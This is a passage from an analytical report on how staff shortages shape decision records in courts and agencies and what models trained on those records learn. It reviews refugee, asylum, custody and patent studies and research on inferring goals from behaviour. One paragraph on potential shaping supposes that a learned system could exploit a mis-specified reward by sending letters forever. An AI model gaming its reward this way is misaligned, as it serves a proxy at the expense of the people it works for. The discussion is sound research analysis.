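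In the simulations, capacity set the threshold in 32% of configurations when the institution gave little weight to missed cases, and in every configuration when it gave them a great deal of weight. An agency that badly wants to help everyone who qualifies is therefore especially likely to leave a decision record that reflects its staffing.

The formula fits tax and child protection agencies better than courts, which have to resolve every case. But it also covers a court's choice between a full hearing and a quick ruling if *h* is the extra time a hearing takes. Some claims that would get a hearing in a quiet court then get a quick ruling in a busy one, much as Israeli small claims did before the extra registrars arrived. The formula leaves out careless mistakes and pressure to reach a particular result. Such pressure may have influenced US immigration judges under the quota.

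### Why small cases can look more important

When cases take different amounts of time, overload does more than raise the threshold. It also changes which cases come first.

Suppose one tax return understates the tax owed by $10,000 and would take an examiner 40 hours to audit, while another understates it by $2,000 and would take four hours. An audit would find $250 an hour on the first return and $500 an hour on the second. With 4,000 hours available, an agency could audit 100 returns like the first and find $1 million, or 1,000 like the second and find $2 million. An agency that wants to recover as much tax as possible should choose returns like the second.

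In the formula, merit is the amount of hidden tax, and *c* is zero if any hidden tax justifies an audit. At a shadow price of $300 an hour, the large return costs $12,000 of examiners' time and the small one costs $1,200, so the agency audits only the small one. If it hired enough examiners to bring the shadow price below $250, it would audit both.

A model trained on the agency's choices learns that returns like the small one call for an audit and returns like the large one don't. The returns don't show the hidden tax, so the model relies on visible differences between the two kinds of return. If the large hidden amounts tend to be in business returns, the model learns to count business income as a reason against an audit. Someone who reads the model's scores as a measure of seriousness would conclude that hiding $2,000 is worse than hiding $10,000.

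If a record included the hours each case took, an analyst could estimate how much those hours had counted against the case. Many records, like the Canadian visa entry, don't include them.

### Busy months and quiet months

Load also varies over time. If the agency in the first example uses a threshold of 0.8 in busy months and 0.5 in quiet ones, and 60% of its cases arrive in busy months, it acts on a case with a merit of 0.65 only 40% of the time. A model that lacks information about the month and gives the more common decision for each kind of case refuses all such cases. It applies the busy-month threshold all year, even though officials had enough time for many of the recorded decisions.

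If the model also receives the date, it can learn both thresholds and predict more accurately, and the date will appear to be an important feature. But laws, governments and the kinds of incoming cases also change over time, so the date may be important for reasons other than load. The same difficulty arises in studies of real records.

### Predicting refugee decisions in Canada

*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) analyses 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. Tribunals granted protection in 27.1% of them. The data include only cases that the authorities made public, which may not be typical.

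The researchers trained a random forest to predict whether a claimant won, then measured how much each feature contributed to the model's splits between grants and refusals. The hearing date contributed most. Contextual features, such as dates, the judge and the city, accounted for 37% of the total contribution, while procedure, evidence and legal citations accounted for 31%. Features central to refugee law, such as the claimant's credibility and the ground of persecution, accounted for only 15%.

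This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure tends to favour features with many possible values, and a date has far more of them than a yes-or-no finding on credibility. When the researchers trained a separate model on each group of features, the model using legal explanations did slightly better than the one using contextual features. The table shows the share of correct predictions on test cases, alongside the share from predicting a refusal every time.

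| Information given to the model | All decisions | Six judges only |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict refusal) | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Judge | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Claimant's details | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| Legal grounds, credibility and other explanations | 74.1% | 72.0% |
| Dates, city, tribunal, type of hearing and judge | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| All features | 79.1% | 77.0% |

The last column comes from a subset of 592 decisions by six judges, three who had refused every claim and three who had above-average grant rates. In this subset, contextual features predicted better than legal explanations, and slightly better than all the features together. The test set must have been small, so a gap of two points may be due to chance. The paper's headline figure of 93.8% also comes from this subset, but it is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, not the share of correct predictions.

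Three of the six judges never granted a claim, but the judge's identity still predicts little because the other three also refused more often than not, granting 165 of their 380 cases (43%). Refusal is therefore the best single guess for all six judges, even though the judge can greatly affect a claimant's chances.

A neural network that read the full text of each decision identified the outcome correctly 94.9% of the time. But that text includes the reasons the tribunal wrote to support the result, so such a model may be recognising the outcome instead of predicting it. French supreme court judgments are an extreme example. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) points out that they introduce an argument with one phrase when the court rejects an appeal and another when it allows one. A model could score very highly by learning the two phrases.

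### Asylum cases in the United States

In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) used a much larger record of 5,975,440 immigration court proceedings. They report that political climate and differences between judges explain 58.5% of the variation in decisions, and conclude that these factors matter more than the merits of a case. Their data contained nothing on the merits, such as the grounds of the claim or the evidence for it, so they could not compare the two directly.

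The 58.5% figure has a more basic problem. The researchers scored each decision's partisanship as the share of comparable cases, decided in a different political climate, that ended the opposite way. Comparable cases had the same nationality, court and five-year period.

In a hypothetical group of applicants, 10% win asylum whichever party is in power. Each grant differs from 90% of the comparable decisions and scores 0.9, while each refusal scores 0.1. A model could work out every decision from these scores, even though politics influenced none of the decisions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the scores from the decisions lets some of the answer leak into the prediction. In a system that refuses 87% of applicants, this leak could account for much of the result.

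The researchers also removed pending cases. Because of the backlog, the remaining cases from 2020 and 2021 were those the courts had finished unusually quickly. The grant rate in the data peaks in 2021, when the number of completed cases falls sharply. We can't tell how much of that peak will remain after the courts have decided the pending cases. A model trained on the completed cases would learn about recent applicants mainly from those whose cases moved fastest.

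One feature, the number of decisions a judge made in a month, comes close to measuring load. Higher numbers went with lower partisanship scores. Refusals tend to have low scores, so busy judges may have refused more often. But the number of decisions measures output, so the pattern may have other explanations. Refusals may be quicker, or some judges may handle more detained people without lawyers, who rarely win asylum.

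### Models of single judges in France

The French study tests whether a model can learn the habits of one judge. Zambrano collected 18,937 appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The law gives judges wide discretion in these cases. A language model extracted the facts from each judgment, and other models then predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

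Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges who had made at least 300 rulings, and a pooled model on the rulings of all the other judges. The pooled model had 20 to 100 times as many rulings to learn from, but with random forests, the single-judge model did better on its own judge's cases for all 13 judges. With each of two other methods, it did better for nine of the 13.

The difference between single-judge and pooled models is real in most of these comparisons but not very stable. The test sets contained about 60 to 165 rulings each. For one judge (pseudonym Orillon), the single-judge random forest had an F1 score of 90.0 against 81.8 for the pooled model, but with another method the pooled model led by 88.6 to 86.5. Siblings could also inflate the single-judge scores, since the rulings come from only 10,306 cases. If one child's ruling is in the training data and a sibling's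 is in the test data, a single-judge model may already have been trained on that family, an advantage the pooled model would not have.

Even if the difference is real, it could have several causes. Each judge works in a court with its own customs, families and caseload. A model of one judge learns the effects of all of these together, and would learn a busy judge's shortcuts along with that judge's views about children.

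Zambrano also cites the Canadian refugee study as strong evidence that individual judges influence outcomes. This overstates the study's findings, because the judge's identity alone predicted outcomes poorly.

### Does reliance on the judge or the date prove unfairness?

Barale and colleagues argue that it does not. Refugee law requires a judgment about danger in a particular country, and a war or a new government can change the right answer from one year to the next. In their data the grant rate rose from 2.5% in 2000 to 40.1% in 2012, which could reflect events abroad, new laws, different judges or a different selection of published cases. Judges may also receive different cases. Claims involving children or LGBTQ people went disproportionately to the three judges who refused everyone, so the courts probably did not assign cases at random.

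A feature can predict a decision because it influenced the official or because it accompanies something else that did. A predictive model alone cannot distinguish the two, so a legitimate explanation for the pattern is also only a possibility until someone tests it. Random assignment of cases allows one such test, because it makes large differences between judges hard to attribute to the cases.

Even a legitimate date effect can cause problems when a model decides future cases. A model built from decision trees treats any date later than its training data like the latest dates in that data. It would therefore apply the strictness of the record's final months to future cases, whether that strictness came from conditions abroad or from a backlog. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a related problem in bail, where a model trained before a reform can keep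 overestimating risks that the reform has reduced. Koepke and Robinson (2018) called these "zombie predictions".

None of these three studies isolates what a model has learned from load. The Canadian data include dates but no measure of caseload, the American data include counts of completed decisions, and the French models use neither. The argument that models learn the effects of load is therefore indirect. Natural experiments show that load changes some decisions, and a model that accurately reproduces those decisions must also reproduce the changes. This reasoning is sound, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in any model now in use.

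Researchers could test whether a model learns the effects of overload by adapting a method from China. Zambrano reports that Wang and colleagues (2021) made several copies of one set of criminal cases and changed the sentences in each copy by known amounts. They trained a model on each copy and confirmed that the differences between the models' sentences were about as large as expected. They then trained models on real cases from different provinces and found that the models gave different sentences for the same facts. A similar study could train one model on decisions from an office's busy period and another on decisions from its quiet period, then compare their decisions on the same files. The office would have to be one where little else had changed between the two periods.

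### Outcomes that nobody observed

A model can predict what happens after a decision instead of imitating the decision itself. In bail cases, for example, it can predict whether a defendant will return to court rather than whether the judge will detain them. This avoids copying the judge's habits directly, but the judge's past decisions still determine which outcomes the model can learn from. If a judge keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back. Tax audit records have the same selective labels problem.

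The missing outcomes matter more when the observed cases are atypical, which they often are because officials notice things that the file leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge detains 40 who seem unreliable in person and releases 60, of whom six miss their hearing. From the released cases, a model would estimate the group's risk at 10%. If 12 of the 40 detained defendants would also have missed their hearings, the true figure is 18%.

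Overload widens the gap in a predictable place. The agency in the first example acts only on cases above 0.8, so it never learns what it would have found in the cases between 0.5 and 0.8, which extra staff would reach. More years of data from the same office wouldn't help, because they would have the same gap. To estimate the effect of a decision reliably, an analyst needs what statisticians call overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of each decision.

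The problem gets worse if the analyst treats unexamined cases as harmless. An unaudited tax return then counts as error-free, and the model learns that moderately suspicious returns are clean. The IRS's random audits guard against this, but child protection agencies have no obvious equivalent, since few people would accept random home visits.

### How a model can shape its own training data

Once an agency uses a model for triage, the model affects which cases officials examine. Their decisions enter the record, and the agency may train its next model on them, which would create a feedback loop.

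If the model that learned a threshold of 0.8 is used in the office with ample staff, officials there examine only the cases it passes to them. All of these are above 0.8, so the officials act on every one. The new record again has a threshold of 0.8, and a model trained on it learns the same number. The constraint artifact remains after the shortage is over because no one examines the cases that would contradict it.

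The threshold can also keep rising. If officials are still busy and turn down the weakest fifth of the cases they receive, they act on 16% of all cases instead of 20%. The next model passes on only that 16%, and if officials again turn down a fifth, they act on 12.8%. After two rounds the threshold has risen from 0.8 to about 0.87, although nobody has changed the rules. The rise would stop if officials accepted every case they received once the workload became manageable.

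Models that learn from outcomes can also produce a loop, depending on how they use error counts. For example, an agency might audit 70 tax returns of one kind and 30 of another, each kind with an error rate of 10%, and find seven errors in the first group and three in the second. If the next model divides audits in proportion to the errors found, it repeats the 70–30 split indefinitely. If it sends every audit to the kind with more errors, the second kind disappears from the record. If it compares errors per audit, the two rates are equal and the original imbalance has no effect.

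An agency can interrupt a feedback loop by sending some cases to officials at random, whatever the model recommends. Canada's visa system samples only likely approvals. It also helps to withhold scores from the people who judge the evidence, as Allegheny County does with its investigators.

### Predicting a decision and valuing it

Predicting a decision means estimating what an official would do with a case, while valuing it means estimating how much good the decision would do or how strongly the rules support it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* illustrates a similar distinction with an umbrella and a drug. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because the umbrella's effect is obvious. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what difference it would make to the patient, which a forecast of the patient's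 health doesn't show.

An American programme with limited places in job-search and training services gave priority to unemployed people whom a model expected to stay on benefits longest. Black and colleagues (2003) improved the model's predictions, but found that a person's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The agency might still choose to put the worst-off first, but that would be a decision about priorities, which it couldn't base on a better forecast alone.

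Past spending can mislead in the same way. Some American health systems used predicted medical costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients cost less than White patients with similar needs because they had more trouble getting treatment. The model predicted costs accurately for both groups, but using those predictions to measure need understated how ill the Black patients were.

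In the office that produced a record, a model that imitates decisions and a system that values them may choose exactly the same cases. With capacity for 20% of cases, both would act above 0.8. Their choices separate when something changes:

- **Staffing.** An imitator keeps the old threshold when the office hires more people. A system that stored the norm and the shadow price separately could lower the price and act on more cases, provided that it had the norm right.
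- **The time a case takes.** If new software cut the 40-hour audit to four hours, it would find $2,500 an hour and should come first. An imitator would still pass over it.
- **The mix of cases.** If a crisis doubled the share of cases above 0.8 to 40%, an imitator would recommend twice as many as the staff could handle. Here the old threshold is too low.

The difference can also matter when nothing in the office has changed, because people may read a prediction as a judgment about the case. For example, a model trained on a child protection team's decisions might give a low score to a teacher's report about a hungry child, because screeners rarely had time for such cases. A new screener could easily take the score to mean that the child is safe.

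## Can the intended norm be recovered from the decisions alone?

A strict norm and a shortage of staff can produce the same decisions. An analyst who has only the decision record can't tell how much of an office's strictness comes from its workload, and more cases of the same kind don't help. This is a failure of identifiability, because the data can't distinguish between the competing explanations.

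Researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour have studied a more general form of this problem. They have proved that what someone wants can't be determined from behaviour alone, and have found assumptions that make the inference possible. Those assumptions must come from outside the record, and wrong ones can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

### Two offices with the same record

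In the threshold model from the previous section, an agency acts on a case if its merit exceeds *c* + λ*h*, where *c* is the norm's own threshold, λ is the shadow price of an hour and *h* is the number of hours the case takes. The overloaded agency in that section's first example had a lenient norm (*c* = 0.5) and too few staff (λ = 0.3), and every case took one hour. An office with the same cases, a strict norm (*c* = 0.8) and ample staff (λ = 0) would make the same decisions, because both act on exactly the cases with merit above 0.8.

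A thousand cases might place the threshold, *c* + λ, between 0.79 and 0.81, and a million would place it almost exactly, but any way of dividing 0.8 between *c* and λ would still fit equally well. These explanations differ only in what they predict for conditions outside the record, such as an increase in staff.

| Explanation | *c* | λ | Share of cases acted on now | Share if staff could handle 40% |
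|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient norm, severe shortage | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Stricter norm, mild shortage | 0.7 | 0.1 | 20% | 30% |
| Strict norm, no shortage | 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

The record contains a little more information if cases take different amounts of time. The lenient office would use a threshold of 0.65 for half-hour cases and 0.8 for one-hour cases. An analyst who knows how long each case takes can see that an extra half hour raises the threshold by 0.15, so λ = 0.3 and *c* = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

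The intended norm can be recovered from the decisions alone only if it does not depend on how long a case takes. A legislature might want stronger grounds for long investigations because they intrude more on families. The higher threshold for long cases would then be part of the norm, but the decisions would look the same as if overload had caused it.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring which goals would explain observed behaviour. It represents goals as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who observes doctors' treatment decisions and wants to know how the doctors weigh risks against benefits. The data contain the situations and the decisions but not the rewards.

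Most methods assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In the standard version, called noisy rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*). *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 choices are random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best option.

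For the lenient office, such a method would recover a reward of *m* − 0.8 for acting on a one-hour case of merit *m*. This reward describes the decisions accurately but treats the shadow price as part of the goal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) warns of a similar mistake in transport research, where a learned reward can include the effects of congestion and unavailable routes. For example, a driver who never crosses a bridge because it is closed would appear to dislike the bridge.

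Inconsistent decisions are ambiguous too. Economists often explain them by influences the analyst can't observe, while a common form of inverse reinforcement learning explains them by randomness in the choice itself. Kang proves that, under matching assumptions, the two models predict the same behaviour. So if officers decide near-identical visa files differently, an analyst can't tell from the decisions whether one officer noticed something the database leaves out or both were guessing in a hurry.

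### Potential shaping

Even when people choose perfectly and face no shortage, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious family of equivalent rewards, now known as potential shaping.

Suppose each situation *s* has a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and every move from *s* to a new situation *s′* adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The best course of action stays the same whatever the potentials are. The added terms cancel along any path except at the two ends, so they don't favour one path over another.

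Suppose an official can decide a new file immediately or first ask the applicant for documents. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the potential is 6 for a complete file and 0 for a new or closed file.

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents and receive them | −2 | +6 | 4 |
| Decide the complete file | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Decide the new file at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |

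The official asks first under both sets of rewards, because asking first earns 8 in total and deciding at once earns 5. But the two sets suggest different values. Under the first, a letter to the applicant is undesirable in itself but leads to a better decision, while under the second it seems worth sending for its own sake.

The difference is harmless as long as a system tracks where each action leads. If an applicant doesn't reply, the file stays new, its potential doesn't change, and sending the letter earns −2 under both versions. But if every applicant in the record replied, the system might learn only that sending a letter is worth 4. In an office where applicants often don't reply, it could then gain by sending letters forever.

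### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

These ambiguities arise even if we know how people turn goals into actions. Usually we don't, because people make mistakes, take shortcuts and run out of time. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a system could learn the goal and the mistakes together.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner covers everything that turns *R* into behaviour, including biases and errors. For an institution, it would also cover fatigue, quotas and shortages. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) equals the observed behaviour.

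Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the goal and always produces the behaviour we observed. The theorem applies even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't remove the ambiguity by itself. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a system then does, some possible goal would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

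The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then construct three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. For an office that acts on cases above 0.8, these would be:

- The office has no goal and simply follows its procedure.
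- Its only goal is to make exactly the decisions it makes.
- Its only goal is to avoid making those decisions, and it always does the opposite of what it wants.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation must be able to produce. Sensible explanations also have opposites that fit the same decisions. If a welfare agency wants to help deserving applicants and mostly succeeds, its decisions equally fit an agency that wants to harm them and mostly fails. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two. The same problems remain if the measure of simplicity also counts computing time.

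### How much does the theorem rule out?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. But human behaviour is itself complicated, so a long explanation in terms of real goals and biases could still be the shortest way to produce it. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they start from a description of the behaviour and add to it.

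The argument may also prove too much. We could just as absurdly divide the history of the universe into empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists everything that ever happened, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. These are good objections to the conjecture, but they don't affect the mirror images, which are about as simple as the originals.

With the two offices, a preference for simplicity does harm. The strict norm requires one number (0.8), while the lenient norm with a shortage requires two (0.5 and 0.3). An analyst who prefers the simpler explanation will always choose the strict norm, and will therefore treat the whole effect of the shortage as something the institution intended.

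However, the theorem allows any planner, and we know enough about real institutions to rule some out. For example, we need not seriously consider that a welfare agency is trying to be cruel and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann call such outside beliefs normative assumptions. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

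Another source of information is how someone reached a decision. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls, so they compare cards and the better hand wins. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show which goal she has. For an institution, the equivalent would be working notes or a memo telling staff to drop weaker cases this month. Institutions often don't keep such papers, as the Canadian visa spreadsheets show.

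Ruling out absurd explanations is also not enough to distinguish the two offices, because both have sensible goals and pursue them competently. The analyst still needs a specific fact or assumption about the shortage.

### Assumptions that separate goals from errors

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two combinations of assumptions. Both assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough alone, because the decisions in every task would also fit a person who has the opposite goal and plans to fail at it. The first combination adds that the person is close to optimal, and the second adds that the researchers already know the person's goal in some of the tasks.

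In an office, these assumptions would mean that officials handle similar cases alike, and that either they usually apply the norm correctly or someone has already established the right answer in some cases. Under heavy load, it is doubtful that decisions are near-optimal, since the lenient office refuses most of the cases that deserve action.

The experiments used simulated agents on a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others had a bias, such as overconfidence or a tendency to be drawn to small nearby rewards. Each type also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse moves. A learning system observed the agents, inferred the rewards and planned its own route. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that it obtained.

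| Agent | Assuming no errors | Assuming random errors | Learning the errors, with some goals known | Learning the errors, assuming near-optimal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Noisy planner | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy and tempted by nearby rewards | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
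| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Assuming the wrong kind of error could greatly reduce the reward a system obtained. After watching a noisy planner, a system that assumed perfect planning obtained 8.5% of the possible reward, compared with 90.7% for one that expected noise. Learning the errors was safer on average, but this method obtained only 2.6% when the researchers removed the starting assumption that agents were close to optimal.

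A system could predict moves well without having found the right goals. On new grids, the version that obtained 2.6% predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves, while the version that obtained 88.5% predicted 63.6%. Prediction accuracy is a rough measure here because several moves are often equally good, but the result is another reason not to judge a learned norm by how well it reproduces past decisions.

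All the agents in the experiments were simulated, and the neural network that represented their planning was inaccurate. For perfect planners, an exact calculation obtained 98.1%, about 10 points more than the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the agents' errors, and recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

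### How wrong can the model of errors be?

An analyst will never have a perfect model of how load affects officials. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of systematic bias and found that a system that treated them as random noise could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. But a system that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise.

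The threshold model gives a similar result. An analyst who knows that the lenient office is overloaded, but estimates the shadow price at 0.2 instead of 0.3, will infer a norm of 0.6. That is closer to the true 0.5 than the 0.8 they would infer by ignoring the shortage.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about preferences than perfect behaviour if the analyst models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with one of four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify their preferences.

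A staff shortage might be informative in the same way, because it forces an office to choose among the cases above its threshold. With ample staff, the office would act on all of them and wouldn't reveal which it considers most important. An analyst can interpret its choices correctly only by knowing about the shortage and how long the cases take.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the model of the person is almost right. However, the proof depends on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model. Roughly, the condition means that making an option more rewarding never makes people turn away from it.

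This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a model of overloaded officials. But Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single true reward, and the two offices' records don't.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a modelling error that resembles overload especially closely, in which the learner is wrong about which options a person had. In the paper's example, a shopper can't properly assess a cheaper package and buys one with flashy packaging instead. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the learner moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

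Suppose a visa officer with two minutes per file refuses an application without asking for a bank statement. If the analyst assumes that the officer could have written to ask for one, the refusal suggests that the officer didn't care what it would show. But if the officer had no time to write, the analyst can't infer from the refusal whether the officer cared.

### Learning limits instead of goals

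Inverse constraint learning starts from the other side, by inferring limits on behaviour instead of goals. It usually takes the reward as known and works roughly as follows:

1. A system learns to pursue the reward without any limits.
2. It compares its behaviour with an expert's and marks as forbidden the situations that it enters and the expert avoids.
3. It learns again under those limits and repeats the comparison.

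For an overloaded office, the method requires knowing the norm, which is what we are trying to recover. If we knew that the norm was 0.5, we could subtract it from the observed threshold of 0.8 to get the shadow price.

Even when the reward is known, inverse constraint learning may not recover the true constraint. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use the example of a driver avoiding a tree. The true constraint is the space the tree occupies, but a good driver also avoids any position from which the car can no longer stop or turn in time. Control engineers call the tree's space and these positions together a backward reachable tube. The driver never enters any of it, so safe driving can't show which part is the tree. The researchers prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the whole tube.

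The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. In simulations with about 200 pairs of starting points and destinations, a sluggish vehicle had a larger tube than an agile one, and the learned constraints roughly matched each vehicle's tube. A constraint learned from the sluggish vehicle would make the agile one needlessly cautious.

A rule learned from past decisions can reflect staffing levels as well as the intended deadline. Suppose an agency must finish every investigation within 60 days of a report, and complex ones take 50 days with current staff. Officials who respect the deadline never start a complex investigation after day 10. From their decisions, a system could learn the rule "never start a complex investigation after day 10." If extra staff cut the time to 25 days, the agency could start as late as day 35, but the learned rule would still forbid it.

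Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only what all of them avoid. For an office, this would mean comparing periods with different staffing levels.

Some newer work does not require a known reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer limits shared by people with different goals. Their method sorts the observed paths into groups, estimates what each group prefers, and looks for places that nobody visits. It marks such a place as forbidden if doing so makes the observed paths sufficiently more likely.

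A test of the method used a grid of 36 squares and two simulated walkers, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks. Neither could cross water. From 20 unlabelled paths, the method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither walker happened to visit.

Decision records have many such gaps, because officials never examine some kinds of cases. A more basic difficulty is that officials in one agency share both the law and the backlog, though their priorities may differ. If none of them opens a certain kind of case, the method would count that as a shared limit whether the law forbids it or nobody has time. It can therefore separate personal preferences from shared limits, but not the limits set by the norm from those caused by the workload.

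### Acting when several norms fit

An analyst can also accept the ambiguity and choose cautiously. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose considering all rewards that fit the data and choosing the action whose worst possible loss across them is smallest. Most existing methods instead pick one of these rewards more or less arbitrarily and treat it as true.

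If the overloaded office only wants to continue as before, the ambiguity is harmless because all the explanations imply the same threshold. It becomes a problem when the office gains enough staff to apply its norm fully and must choose a new threshold.

Suppose the analyst is sure that the true norm lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The cautious choice is the midpoint, 0.65. In this model the loss grows with the square of the distance from the true norm, so the worst possible loss at 0.65 is a quarter of that from keeping 0.8.

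But the record supplies only the upper end of that range. If the analyst could not rule out a norm of zero, the cautious choice would fall to 0.4. Lazzati and Metelli also calculate the worst loss possible under the best cautious choice. If that loss is too large, they advise collecting more information or accepting a weaker guarantee.

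## Can changes in workload show what officials would decide with more time?

The lenient office and the strict office make the same decisions while each can handle only 20% of its cases. If both hire more staff, their decisions may start to differ, and the difference is evidence about their norms. An analyst with records from both busy and quiet periods can therefore answer questions that records from a single period can't, however many cases they cover.

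Two legal scholars have used this approach to estimate how US patent examiners would decide if they had more time. Other methods model a decision-maker's limits directly, for example by estimating how far ahead a chess player thinks. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on games, consumer choices and simulations, not on the records of courts or agencies.

### How far does the threshold fall?

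In the running example, the merit of cases is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every case takes one hour. The lenient office's norm is to act on cases with merit above 0.5, and the strict office's is to act on those above 0.8.

| Share of cases the staff can handle | Lenient office's threshold | Strict office's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
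| 60% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At 35%, the lenient office spends its extra hours on cases between 0.65 and 0.8. The strict office leaves its extra hours unused because none of the remaining cases meets its norm. At 60%, the lenient office has spare hours too, and its threshold stays at 0.5.

Suppose the analyst has records only from the periods when the offices could handle 20% and 35% of cases. The lenient office's norm can't be above 0.65, but it could be 0.65, 0.5 or 0.2. In general, the lowest threshold an office has used is an upper bound on its norm. It equals the norm only if the office had more hours at the time than it wanted to use.

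The clearest sign of slack is a threshold that stops falling while capacity keeps rising. Even this sign can be misleading, because staff might use the extra hours to examine the same number of cases more thoroughly. To rule that out, the analyst needs to know how long each case took.

### From two periods to a prediction

These observations suggest a procedure:

1. Record the load on each official and the hours available for each case.
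2. Find a change in load that has nothing to do with the content of the cases.
3. Estimate how decisions on similar cases shift when the load changes.
4. Use that estimate to predict what officials would decide at low load.

The extra registrars in Israel and the surge of immigration appeals in the United States are suitable changes for the second step. The quota for US immigration judges is less suitable because it came with political pressure to order removals.

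An analyst who thinks workload shouldn't affect decisions can't remove its effects by deleting it from the data. Suppose an office approves applications with merit above 0.8 in busy months and above 0.5 in quiet ones. Seasonal workers and students all apply with a merit of 0.65, but 80% of the seasonal workers apply in busy months, compared with 20% of the students. The office therefore approves 20% of the seasonal workers and 80% of the students, and without the workload data, the analyst can't see that this gap comes from when they applied.

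| | Seasonal workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the record | 20% | 80% |
| Predicted rate, load deleted | 20% | 80% |
| Predicted rate, load included and set to "quiet" | 100% | 100% |

A model without the load variable treats being a seasonal worker as a reason to refuse. Adding the variable means the model can attribute those refusals to busy months instead. The analyst then sets the load to "quiet" for every new case, whatever month it arrives in, and the difference between the groups disappears.

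Changes in workload can show what officials would decide with more time only if the record includes similar cases from quiet months. Without those cases, the prediction depends on the type of model. A straight line through the lenient office's thresholds at 20% and 35% capacity would predict a threshold of 0.40 at 60% capacity. A model built from decision trees would predict 0.65, the threshold at the highest capacity in its training data. The true threshold is 0.5, but the training data don't show where the norm stops the threshold from falling further.

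### A test on patent examiners

The US Patent and Trademark Office comes closest to a real test of this procedure. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and the time they are allotted depends on the field of technology and their pay grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed individual examiners through their promotions. Each promotion cuts the time allotted to an application by about 10 to 15%, according to a comment Frakes and Wasserman (2017) sent to the office.

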